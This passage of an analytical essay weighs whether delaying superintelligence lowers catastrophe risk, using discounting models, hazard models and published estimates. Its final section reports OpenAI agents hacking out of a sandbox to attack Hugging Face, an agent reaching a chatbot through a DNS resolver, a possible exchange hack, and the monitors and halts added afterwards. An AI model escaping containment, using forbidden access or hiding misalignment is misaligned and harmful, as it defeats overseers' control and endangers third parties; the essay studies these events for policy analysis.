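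The acceptable risk also depends on the alternative to launching. Ana would launch at a risk of 97 percent if the only alternative were never having superintelligence. If she can wait while research makes progress at her estimated rate, her limit is 32 percent. Her values and beliefs are the same in both cases, so two people who give different acceptable risks may only be answering different questions.

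Bostrom mentions critics who think it wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. In his model, someone who refuses to launch today at a 10 percent risk must have a ρ + r, the sum of their discount rate and the rate at which they think research reduces risk, of at least 0.22. They might not discount at all and think research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, or they might think research is useless and discount the future at 22 percent a year. Most such critics are probably thinking instead of future generations, whom the model leaves out, but their refusal alone does not show which of these reasons they have.

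Concern for fewer people can also look like pessimism about research. In Binder's model, the acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the background risk, h, to r. Suppose one government cares only about its own survival and puts h at 1 percent and r at 0.1, while another cares about all of humanity and puts h at 0.1 percent and r at 0.01. Both have the same limit, 9 percent, but the second would take ten times as long to reach it, about 79 years from a starting risk of 20 percent.

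Binder worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles. Techniques that lower the risk to a level such an actor accepts could lead it to launch earlier than it otherwise would. But a government's willingness to launch at a 9 percent risk is not enough to show that it is selfish, so applying this warning to a particular government requires knowing how much it believes more research would reduce the risk.

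### When impatience favours speed

So far, a year of life after launch has been exactly as good as a year now. Let Q be the number of times better it would be. Bostrom's acceptable risk then becomes

p* = [ m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/Q ] / (m₀ + ρ + r).

As Q grows, this approaches

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

The discount rate is now in the numerator as well as the denominator, and raising it raises the acceptable risk. Ana's limit is 33 percent, compared with 32 percent if life after launch were no better than now. Cleo's is 71 percent, compared with 14. She would launch at once at today's risk of 20 percent, because each year of waiting reduces the value to her of the benefits of launch by a tenth. Life after launch would need to be only 12 percent better than life now to eliminate her seven-year wait.

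Ben would wait 2.2 years even for an infinitely good future. A better future strengthens his reason to reach it soon and his reason to avoid losing it in a failed launch by the same amount. He and Cleo agreed on the acceptable risk only because both expected life after launch to be no better than life now.

The effect of discounting changes direction when Q exceeds

1 + (m₀ − m₁) / r.

At an r of 0.05, impatience favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be more than about 1.5 times as good as life now. At 0.15 the turning point is about 1.2, and at 0.01 it is 3.4. So the effect of a value, impatience, depends on two beliefs: how fast research makes AI safer and how good life with superintelligence would be. (People may also disagree about Q because they value different kinds of life.)

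Suppose the risk today is 50 percent, high enough that Ana also wants to wait. If life after launch would be no better than life now, Ana waits 8.7 years and Cleo waits 25.6. If it would be ten times as good, Ana waits 8.2 years and Cleo launches at once. Cleo is equally impatient in both cases, but an observer would probably call her timid in the first and reckless in the second.

A person can want speed without being impatient. At a risk of 20 percent, Ana wants to launch today even though she does not discount the future at all.

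People's circumstances don't reliably predict their verdicts either. Bostrom argues that old, sick or miserable people have the most to gain from an early launch, but warns that they may not say they want one. They may think advanced AI is more dangerous than other people do, or expect less from life after it. An old person may also prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. So a survey that found older people more opposed to an early launch would not show that they cared less about their own survival.

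### Dislike of gambles, or doubts about the prize

Risk aversion is easiest to see when the choice is between launching now and never launching, because r then plays no part. Bostrom's power utility function values a life of x years in proportion to x^(1 − γ), so that extra years add less and less to a life that is already long. A person would then accept an immediate launch at any risk below

1 − (40 / 1400)^(1 − γ).

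With no risk aversion, the limit is 97 percent. It falls to 93 percent at a γ of 0.26, Bostrom's central value, and to 83 percent at 0.5. Health economists usually find γ values between about 0.15 and 0.35, which put the limit between 95 and 90 percent.

These figures may understate how much people dislike gambling with their lives. At a γ of 0.26, a person should accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining lifespan. Someone who would refuse that gamble even at a 20 percent chance of death must have a γ of at least 0.68, and should not accept more than a 68 percent risk from a launch. At a γ of 1, the limit falls to zero because no length of life can make up for any chance of immediate death.

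Expecting less from a successful launch can lower the limit just as risk aversion does. A person with no risk aversion who expected success to give people 237 years instead of 1,400 would also set the limit at 83 percent. The limit would be 93 percent at 556 years, and 33 percent if superintelligence failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years. Someone who refuses a gamble that others accept may therefore be more averse to risk or expect less from success. Neither explanation concerns safety research, so showing this person that alignment is making rapid progress would not settle whether they should prefer a launch today to no launch ever.

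### Separating beliefs from desires

Statisticians and economists faced the problem of separating beliefs from values long before the AI pause debate. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles follow certain rules of consistency, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This seemed to let observers separate what people believe from what they want by watching how they bet.

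The separation works only with an extra assumption. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let p be the probability that a person gives to some event, and u the value to them of a payment if the event happens. For any other probability q above zero,

p × u = q × (p/q × u).

A person's choices depend only on the product of probability and value, so an observer can explain the same choices with a different probability by adjusting the value to compensate. Suppose someone has no preference between a bet that pays a prize if an event happens and one that pays the same prize if it doesn't. They may think the chances are even and value the prize equally in both cases, or they may think the event has only a 1-in-3 chance and value the prize twice as much if it happens. Savage's rules allow both descriptions.

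Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of the same payment varies with the state of the world. To infer a single set of probabilities from people's choices, observers have to assume that utility is not state-dependent. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a "convention" that Savage's rules do not imply. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and David Schmeidler had earlier worked within Savage's framework but let utility vary with events. Many sets of probabilities then fitted the same choices, so Karni and Schmeidler had to give a separate economic reason for picking one.

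Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were equally valuable to her either way, her indifference would mean she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. If it is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she gives him only 75 percent. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the difficulty serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

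A catastrophe caused by AI is an extreme case of state-dependent utility, because money is useless to people who are dead. Nobody would buy a ticket that pays a million dollars if humans go extinct, however likely they thought extinction was. Paying the pessimist in advance avoids this problem, but it again makes ρ hard to tell apart from beliefs. Suppose someone accepts $100 today and agrees to repay $125 in a year if humans are still around. The deal breaks even for someone who does not discount the future and thinks extinction within the year has a 20 percent probability. It also breaks even for someone who thinks extinction is impossible and discounts the future at 22 percent a year.

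Economists have proposed several ways to recover people's beliefs. Jacques Drèze studied moral hazard, where people can influence which state occurs. He and Aldo Rustichini argued that observers can separate beliefs from state-dependent utility only to the extent that people have such influence. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that the problem is less severe when people do not maximise expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise finds that observers can often recover both beliefs and values once they stop assuming expected utility. Others would ask people what they believe instead of inferring it from their choices.

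AI developers influence the probability of catastrophe, but their efforts are hard to interpret because people disagree about how effective they are. In Charles Jones's model of safety spending, whether to spend anything depends on the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the lives at risk. Someone who thinks spending is half as effective as another person does, but values the lives twice as highly, reaches the same answer.

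Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something related in which the person has no stake. Suppose the paralysed man has joined a trial that gives him an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but whatever the outcome, she does not care which treatment he had. Researchers can therefore offer her bets on which treatment he received, some that pay out only if he recovers and others that pay out only if he does not.

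Suppose the bets show that she would give a 60 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovered, and a 20 percent chance if he did not. The overall chance that he had the drug is 50 percent, so she must give him a 75 percent chance of recovery, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. Bayes' rule then gives a 60 percent chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method would fail if she thought the drug had no effect, because the two conditional estimates would be equal.

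The method also needs a payment that is worth something in every possible outcome, so it can't measure beliefs about extinction. It might measure beliefs about an irreversible loss of control over AI, provided that people survived and still had a use for money.

### Impatience in repeated choices

When people make a series of decisions over time, observers also have to infer their discount rates. Economists study decisions such as whether to work, stay in education or adopt a new technology with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks one of a few options in each period while taking later periods into account. These models include a discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, so 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of about 10 percent. In 1994 John Rust proved that choices alone do not determine the discount factor. Komarova,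 Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with the more general point that researchers cannot recover both the discount factor and the payoffs without assuming something about the form of the payoffs.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much information is missing from observed choices. Researchers can pick any discount factor and still find payoffs that reproduce those choices exactly. A student who stays at school may care a lot about future earnings, or may ignore the future and enjoy school. Manski had shown that for every model of people who look ahead, there is a model of people who care only about the present and make the same choices.

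Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show what information is missing by counting equations and unknowns. If people can be in J situations and have K options in each, the model provides 2JK equations for 2JK + J + 1 unknowns. Researchers usually set the payoff of one option to zero in every situation, which supplies J of the J + 1 missing pieces of information but leaves the discount factor undetermined.

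Most researchers assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Several studies that estimated it found values below 0.9, suggesting that people are often more impatient than economists assume. Even the conventional range is wide enough to reverse a verdict on a pause. For someone with Ana's beliefs and a starting risk of 20 percent, the best choice is to launch now if the discount factor is 0.99, but to wait almost eight years if it is 0.9.

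Better evidence comes from changes that affect the future but not the present. If a household buys solar panels today because the government has announced a rule that will raise its energy costs in a few years, the household must give some weight to the future. Economists call the assumption that present payoffs stay the same an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, found that one such restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a few possible values but not always to one. It does give a single value in optimal stopping problems, where the person decides when to end a process. Hao and colleagues narrow the possibilities further with common economic assumptions, such as that payoffs rise with some quantity but more slowly as it grows.

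This result seems relevant because choosing when to launch superintelligence is an optimal stopping problem, but these methods need records of many choices in many situations. Humanity would launch superintelligence once, and an observer of the pause debate has only one verdict from each person, or at most a few as circumstances change.

The methods also require the researcher to know what people expect. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's beliefs about how their situation will change are correct. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, drop that assumption and recover beliefs from choices, but they have to take the discount factor as known. They applied this method to American survey data on whether women work. Low-income households were too optimistic about their incomes rising, and high-income households were too worried about theirs falling. With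 accurate expectations, women in low- and middle-income households would have worked more and those in high-income households less. A researcher who assumed accurate expectations would have misjudged how much these women wanted to work.

Saving for retirement is a closer parallel to the pause debate, because false beliefs can look like impatience. An and colleagues cite research by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, who compared official mortality statistics with people's beliefs about how long they would live. They found that mistaken beliefs led young people to save 30 percent too little. An economist who saw only their savings might have concluded that they cared too little about their old age.

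The usual remedy is to ask people what they expect and combine their answers with their choices. Without those answers, economists must assume either the beliefs or the discount rate to estimate the other. Disputants do the same when they guess at one another's motives. If Ana assumes that everyone shares her estimate of research and hears only that Ben would launch at a risk of 13.9 percent, she will conclude that he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, when he does not discount it at all. If Ben assumes that everyone is as patient as he is and hears the same figure for Cleo, he will conclude that she puts r at 0.15, three times her real estimate.

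## Estimates of how much risk a period of delay removes

Ana, Ben and Cleo's values of r are invented. In the real debate, few people have published a figure for how much risk a period of delay would remove, and those few based their figures on their own judgement. Many of the figures come from people connected with one small organisation.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In August 2026, a week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, it published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes several ways for the US government to slow American companies down. The proposal is mostly about takeoff, the period between AI that can do all of a company's software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task.

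In the project's worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The risk falls to about 40 percent, and the US stays ahead of China, under a "safety-case" regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government sets a limit on it. The project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

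A fall of 35 points is far larger than the break-even reduction, which is about 0.2 points for a year of delay if someone starts at 75 percent and counts only the deaths of existing people. But the regime would provide more than time. A company with a limit on its risk would have a reason to choose safer and less efficient designs, pay for more monitoring, and withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. The project does not divide the 35 points between these measures and the delay. It translates the 40 percent into a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which fits a takeoff of about 18 months. Over 30 months, the monthly figure would be nearer 0.6 percent.

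Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, made a fuller set of estimates for its *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces them. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The table converts these chances into risks of takeover.

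| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| US regulation buys time | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| The US sabotages China's AI projects, by physical attack if necessary | about 3 years | 50% |
| The US and China agree to a verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

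The risk falls as takeoff gets longer, but not in proportion. Between the first two rows, takeoff lengthens by about five weeks and the risk drops by 15 points. Between the third and fourth, takeoff lengthens by a year and a half and the risk drops by only 5 points. Lifland must therefore attribute much of the improvement to how people use the time and how much conflict the plan causes, so an average reduction per year would be meaningless.

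Lifland's estimate for US regulation is 55 percent, while the figure in the worked example is 40. The two are compatible because his estimate is a median covering good and bad versions of the policy, while the example is of a regime that works. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that the international slowdown is much better than the other plans in the table.

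Not all of his colleagues share his numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, puts the chance of total catastrophe under the international plan at roughly 15 percent, according to his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author of *AI 2040*, estimated in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) that the risk of takeover was 7 percent if strong international cooperation allowed ten years of careful work, and 75 percent in the least favourable of his five cases. He too varied political will, effort and time together across these cases.

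### How Gan gets a monthly rate from two judgements

Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to account for the difference between the project's figures of 75 and 40 percent. His model follows a single leading developer through takeoff. He treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to, so methods discovered this month still protect the stronger models built next year.

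Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of operating a model, and it builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the months to learn something.

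The total hazard per month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. If H is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and 40 percent to 0.511.

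Gan assumes that the whole improvement comes from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, the company keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, as it would have done anyway, and its total computing power does not grow. Afterwards it develops AI exactly as it would have done a year earlier. The first model of the takeoff is not very dangerous, so operating it for the extra year adds only 0.018 to the total hazard. For the total to be 0.511, the year's research must reduce the hazard from the rest of the takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493, or 35.6 percent of its original level. If the research progresses evenly, each month of it removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard that still remains.

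The 8.3 percent follows from the project's two judgements and Gan's assumption about the pause, so it is not independent evidence for the fall from 75 to 40 percent. Gan himself calls the figures judgements and writes, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

The rate is also sensitive to the judgements. If the pause left a risk of 55 percent, which is Lifland's figure for US regulation, the same calculation would give 4.7 percent a month.

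That difference matters a lot to a regulator who limits risk and lets the delay vary. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At the fitted rate of research, a company that slows down just enough to meet the limit finishes a year late. It needs 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 if research is a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, so Gan also asks when a regulator can guarantee both the risk limit and a maximum delay of one year. Below 57 percent of the fitted productivity, no policy can guarantee both. The rate of 4.7 percent a month is just under that threshold.

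### What the fitted rate would mean for other people

Many people think the risk is far below 75 percent. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. The next table applies Gan's 12-month pause to these starting points, first at the fitted rate of research and then at a tenth of that rate. The last column gives the break-even reduction for someone who counts only the deaths of existing people.

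| Catastrophe probability without a pause | Removed at the fitted rate | Removed at a tenth of the rate | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 2.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 14.9 points | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 6.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 3.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

At the fitted rate, everyone except the person who puts the risk at 1 percent should want the year of delay, even if they care nothing for future generations. At a tenth of that rate, the person at 5 percent should proceed without the delay, and the person at 10 percent should be almost indifferent. Somebody who puts the risk at 5 percent and opposes a pause could therefore have the same values as somebody who supports one, but think that safety research achieves a tenth as much.

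When the probability is low, the fitted rate corresponds to an r of about 1, so research removes nearly two thirds of the remaining risk in a year. Gan's number is at the optimistic end of beliefs about research in this debate, although it comes from an organisation known for pessimism about AI. In this example, a high estimate of the danger goes with a high estimate of the return to delay because there is so much risk to remove.

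### Why a late pause can add risk

A month of pause early in takeoff has a different effect from a month near the end. Gan compares what the month protects with what it costs:

hazard saved by a month = (m × A) − w.

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. At the start of takeoff these are 1.386, 0.086 and 0.002, so the first month of pause lowers total hazard by about 0.117.

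A pause removes less risk the later it begins, because there is less danger ahead to reduce and the current model is more dangerous to operate. In Gan's scenario, progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The total hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of all the danger comes in the last three months. With the usual share of compute devoted to safety research, a pause that begins after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely. Just before the end, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a roughly 44 percent chance of catastrophe.

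The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It cares most about slowing down late in takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the extra time they provide comes early, when capabilities are relatively low.

The two disagree mainly about whether research gets more productive as models improve. Gan's basic scenario holds research productivity constant. He also tries one version in which it triples during takeoff, and another in which half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end because it applied only to weaker models. Neither change makes much difference by itself. With both together, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start of takeoff to month 9.2, and the pause removes 47.9 points of risk instead of 44.8.

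Late pauses also look better if the danger continues after takeoff, since the extra knowledge would then reduce the risk in the years that follow. The risk Gan attributes to waiting assumes that the company keeps running its latest model. A company that shut down a dangerous model while it studied the problem would avoid much of the state hazard. The AI Futures Project has this in mind when it says that, after catching a model trying to align its successor to itself, you really want to stop using that model.

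### What the paused compute is for

A pause on stronger models leaves companies with a lot of spare compute. Gan assumes that half of normal learning requires no dedicated compute, because companies learn from studying the models they have already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Under these assumptions, the results of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff depend heavily on how companies use the compute.

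| Use of compute during the pause | Later hazard removed per month | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 4.2% | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 8.3% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed from capability research | 17% | 15% |
| Safety research gets everything | 21% | 9% |

All four rows assume that after the pause the company develops AI at the speed it would have chosen without one. The length of the pause and the underlying productivity of research are the same in every row, yet one pause removes 18 points of risk and another removes 66. Two people could argue about whether "a one-year pause" is worthwhile without noticing that they have different rows in mind.

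The pause in the first row is the simplest to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap because auditors can check fairly easily that a company is using all its compute to serve customers. Checking that a company is doing safety research is harder, since much research improves both safety and capabilities. For a longer slowdown, the project suggests that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, and publish nearly all the results of that research. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then also be helping its competitors.

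Even so, Gan finds that if safety research is useless, a slowdown of this kind would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer operating each dangerous model. A rule that let companies use only older models in their AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay late in takeoff.

### Reasons to expect a large return

Greenblatt gives the most explicit argument that delay would achieve a lot. He thinks AI systems might go from matching human researchers to being vastly superhuman in less than a year. Without a pause, people would have perhaps a few months with systems that could do all the important safety work, and developers would spend something like 7 percent of their effort on it. He proposes pausing for two years at that point and putting about 70 percent of the effort into alignment. Researchers would then have ten times as long,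 with ten times as much effort at any given moment.

That is a hundred times as much work, but it would produce only roughly 22 times as much knowledge, because under Gan's square-root rule ten times the share of compute makes learning only about 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 30 percent and thinks the two years would cut it by a half or perhaps a third, a reduction of 10 to 15 percentage points.

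Greenblatt's estimate amounts, in Gan's terms, to removing about 2 or 3 percent of the hazard each month. Gan's fitted rate, with 70 percent of compute on safety, would be about 18 percent a month. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt would pause only if takeoff looked fast and alignment was not clearly solved. He seems to expect between a tenth and a sixth as much from research as Gan's fit implies, but he still wants the pause. His estimate is many times the reduction needed to make up for two years of deaths.

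Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to favour slowing down in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. As Gan summarises the argument, slower progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, and they can now get much more done in that time because current models are much better to work with than earlier ones. Gan adds that this is a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can use.

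In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers that request premature, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Amodei now thinks the situation has changed, because AI systems have begun to help build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

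Amodei's reasons for changing his verdict are all factual. They concern the danger, which he thinks is growing faster than before, and how much researchers can learn from the models they now have. He still cares about the harm that delay can do, and in the same essay he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An opponent who heard only that Amodei wanted AI to slow down could easily assume that he gave little weight to such deaths.

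In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This counts against treating the risk as constant, as Jones did in his simplest model. It does not by itself favour delay, because developers might make better choices without taking longer.

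A period of delay may also remove more risk if AI systems do the research themselves. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. This works only if those systems are honest and trying to help. Kokotajlo considers it quite plausible that they would be misaligned and able to hide it, in which case delay would achieve much less.

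### Reasons to expect little, or a loss

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written during the argument over the six-month letter, set out much of the case that delay removes little risk. Belrose argued that alignment researchers make progress by trying their methods on real systems, and that they would lose this feedback during a pause. Belrose also argued that hardware would accumulate and that development would move to places less concerned with safety. People still make all three arguments in 2026, though each depends on details that have changed or that a pause could be designed to avoid.

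The argument about feedback is strongest against a pause that freezes everything. Researchers with only weak models to study may spend the pause on problems that stronger models will not have, which is close to Amodei's complaint about 2023. Greenblatt's pause would stop only the growth of general capability. Companies could keep deploying their existing systems, finding uses for them and making them cheaper, so researchers would keep learning from what happened. Someone who expects no progress without feedback could agree that Greenblatt's pause would help and still be right to reject a complete freeze.

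Kokotajlo warns that if governments agreed to a slowdown and the agreement later collapsed, companies might resume with stockpiled compute, ten or even a hundred times as much as they would otherwise have had. The last and most dangerous part of takeoff would then be even faster. *AI 2040* proposes that the US and China each put their new data centres where the other could ensure they were destroyed if the agreement failed.

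Gan finds that stockpiling compute during a pause can instead reduce the risk. In his scenario, safety research achieves nothing, and a company pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff while its compute continues to grow. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the company spends an extra year with a fairly harmless model and then has enough compute to get through the dangerous ones more quickly. A similar pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, since the model in use during the wait would already be dangerous.

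This result depends on the assumption that a given step in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If developers make more mistakes when they hurry, or have no time to notice warning signs, a burst of progress after the pause could cancel the benefit. So people who agree that compute will accumulate during a pause may still disagree about whether that makes the pause safer or more dangerous.

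The effect of relocation depends on who continues development. Suppose that a careful company could lower the risk of its own launch from 20 to 15 percent by waiting a year, but there is a 1-in-5 chance that a careless rival will launch first, at a risk of 50 percent. The overall risk with the delay is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50, or 22 percent, which is two percentage points higher than without it, even though the company made its own launch safer. With these numbers, the delay lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below 1 in 7.

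*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies that care about alignment. SURA is the view that these companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, and at the last possible moment, when they can study nearly superintelligent systems. A company that stopped earlier and alone might give up its lead without gaining months to study such systems.

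However, slowing AI development in one country also affects its rivals' progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is about four to eight months ahead of China in capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. American companies are also vulnerable to theft by foreign governments. The project suggests that slowing capabilities while improving security could increase the American lead by the time AI is superhuman. People who oppose a pause because "China will win" may therefore disagree with its supporters over the factual question of how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

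### Why a rate per year is not enough

How much a year would help depends on the kind of pause. A pause today lets researchers study today's models, while a pause in the middle of takeoff might give them systems that can do the research. Bostrom's model with bursts of progress allows for this difference, but his basic model and the table of break-even reductions do not.

Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about when to begin slowing AI development. They are confident that the US should slow it aggressively once AI can replace a company's software engineers, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think that aggressive slowing today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They attribute this disagreement partly to their different forecasts. They all want to reduce existential risk and work on the same proposals,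 so in this case an outsider has good grounds for suspecting that the disagreement comes from beliefs rather than values.

Estimates also differ in the shape of the decline in risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese assumed that the risk from AI falls linearly the later AI arrives. On that assumption, the tenth year of research removes as many percentage points of risk as the first, and the risk reaches zero on a definite date. If researchers solve the easier problems first, it is more realistic to assume that each year removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

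The claim that a year of delay removes two points of risk does not specify how much later years would remove. If a 20 percent risk falls by two points every year, it reaches zero after ten years. If it instead falls by a tenth of what remains each year, it also drops two points in the first year, but the tenth year removes less than 0.8 points and leaves a risk of 7 percent. Someone who counts only deaths at today's rate would stop waiting at about the same time in both cases, but would expect a safe launch in the first and a 7 percent chance of disaster in the second.

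Kokotajlo thinks that a few months, or even a year, would probably not be enough, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their training with a different design. If he is right, the first months of delay could remove very little risk and later years a great deal, which fits neither curve. Someone who believed this might dismiss a six-month pause as useless and still support a pause of ten years.

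## What actual pauses and the record of safety research show

The figures from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are judgements, and Gan is right that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But OpenAI paused work on its strongest models twice in 2026, biologists have paused dangerous experiments, and researchers now publish figures on how quickly they can correct particular faults in AI models.

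None of this directly measures how much risk a delay removes. That would require comparing launches that followed a delay with launches that did not, and humanity will probably launch superintelligence only once. If the launch goes well, nobody will know whether the risk had been 20 percent or 17. Even if people could repeat the launch, they would need about 2,600 launches with the delay and 2,600 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Observers have to rely on indirect signs, such as what people did with the time and how fast they solved the problems they could measure.

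### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and later that month paused training for two weeks.

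OpenAI described this summer pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the newest models it meant to release. It had also stopped running its strongest models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could safely resume. The two weeks were over by the time of the statement, but they were only part of the delay, because OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

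OpenAI spent the two-week pause mainly on containment and monitoring. Engineers isolated model-written programs more strictly and cut risky work off from the internet. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should halt the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The company keeps paying for that computing power after the pause, so some of the added safety comes from continued spending rather than from the pause itself.

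A smaller escape led to the September pause. On 20 September, an agent without permission to use the internet was taking a test of how well it could search for information. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which converts web addresses into computers' numerical addresses, and sent queries through the resolver to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October.

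OpenAI set out its safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* that monitors had caught the model exploiting a configuration error. OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access, and teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes to find weak points. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and halts the work automatically. Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Each model must pass a safety review before employees can use it and another before public release. Some of these measures had begun in the summer, so it is hard to attribute a particular improvement to either pause.

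### Why the pauses give no measured fall in risk

When Kahn wrote, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents up to 20 July and only one after that date, counts that might seem to measure the improvement. An optimist can point out that the later escape was minor and monitors caught it. Kahn concludes that the summer's improvements were insufficient, because a model escaped about a month after OpenAI announced them.

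The counts cannot settle this, because much of OpenAI's research was still on hold in August, which gave models fewer chances to escape, while wider monitoring may have caught incidents that staff would previously have missed. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so the count of one may be too low.

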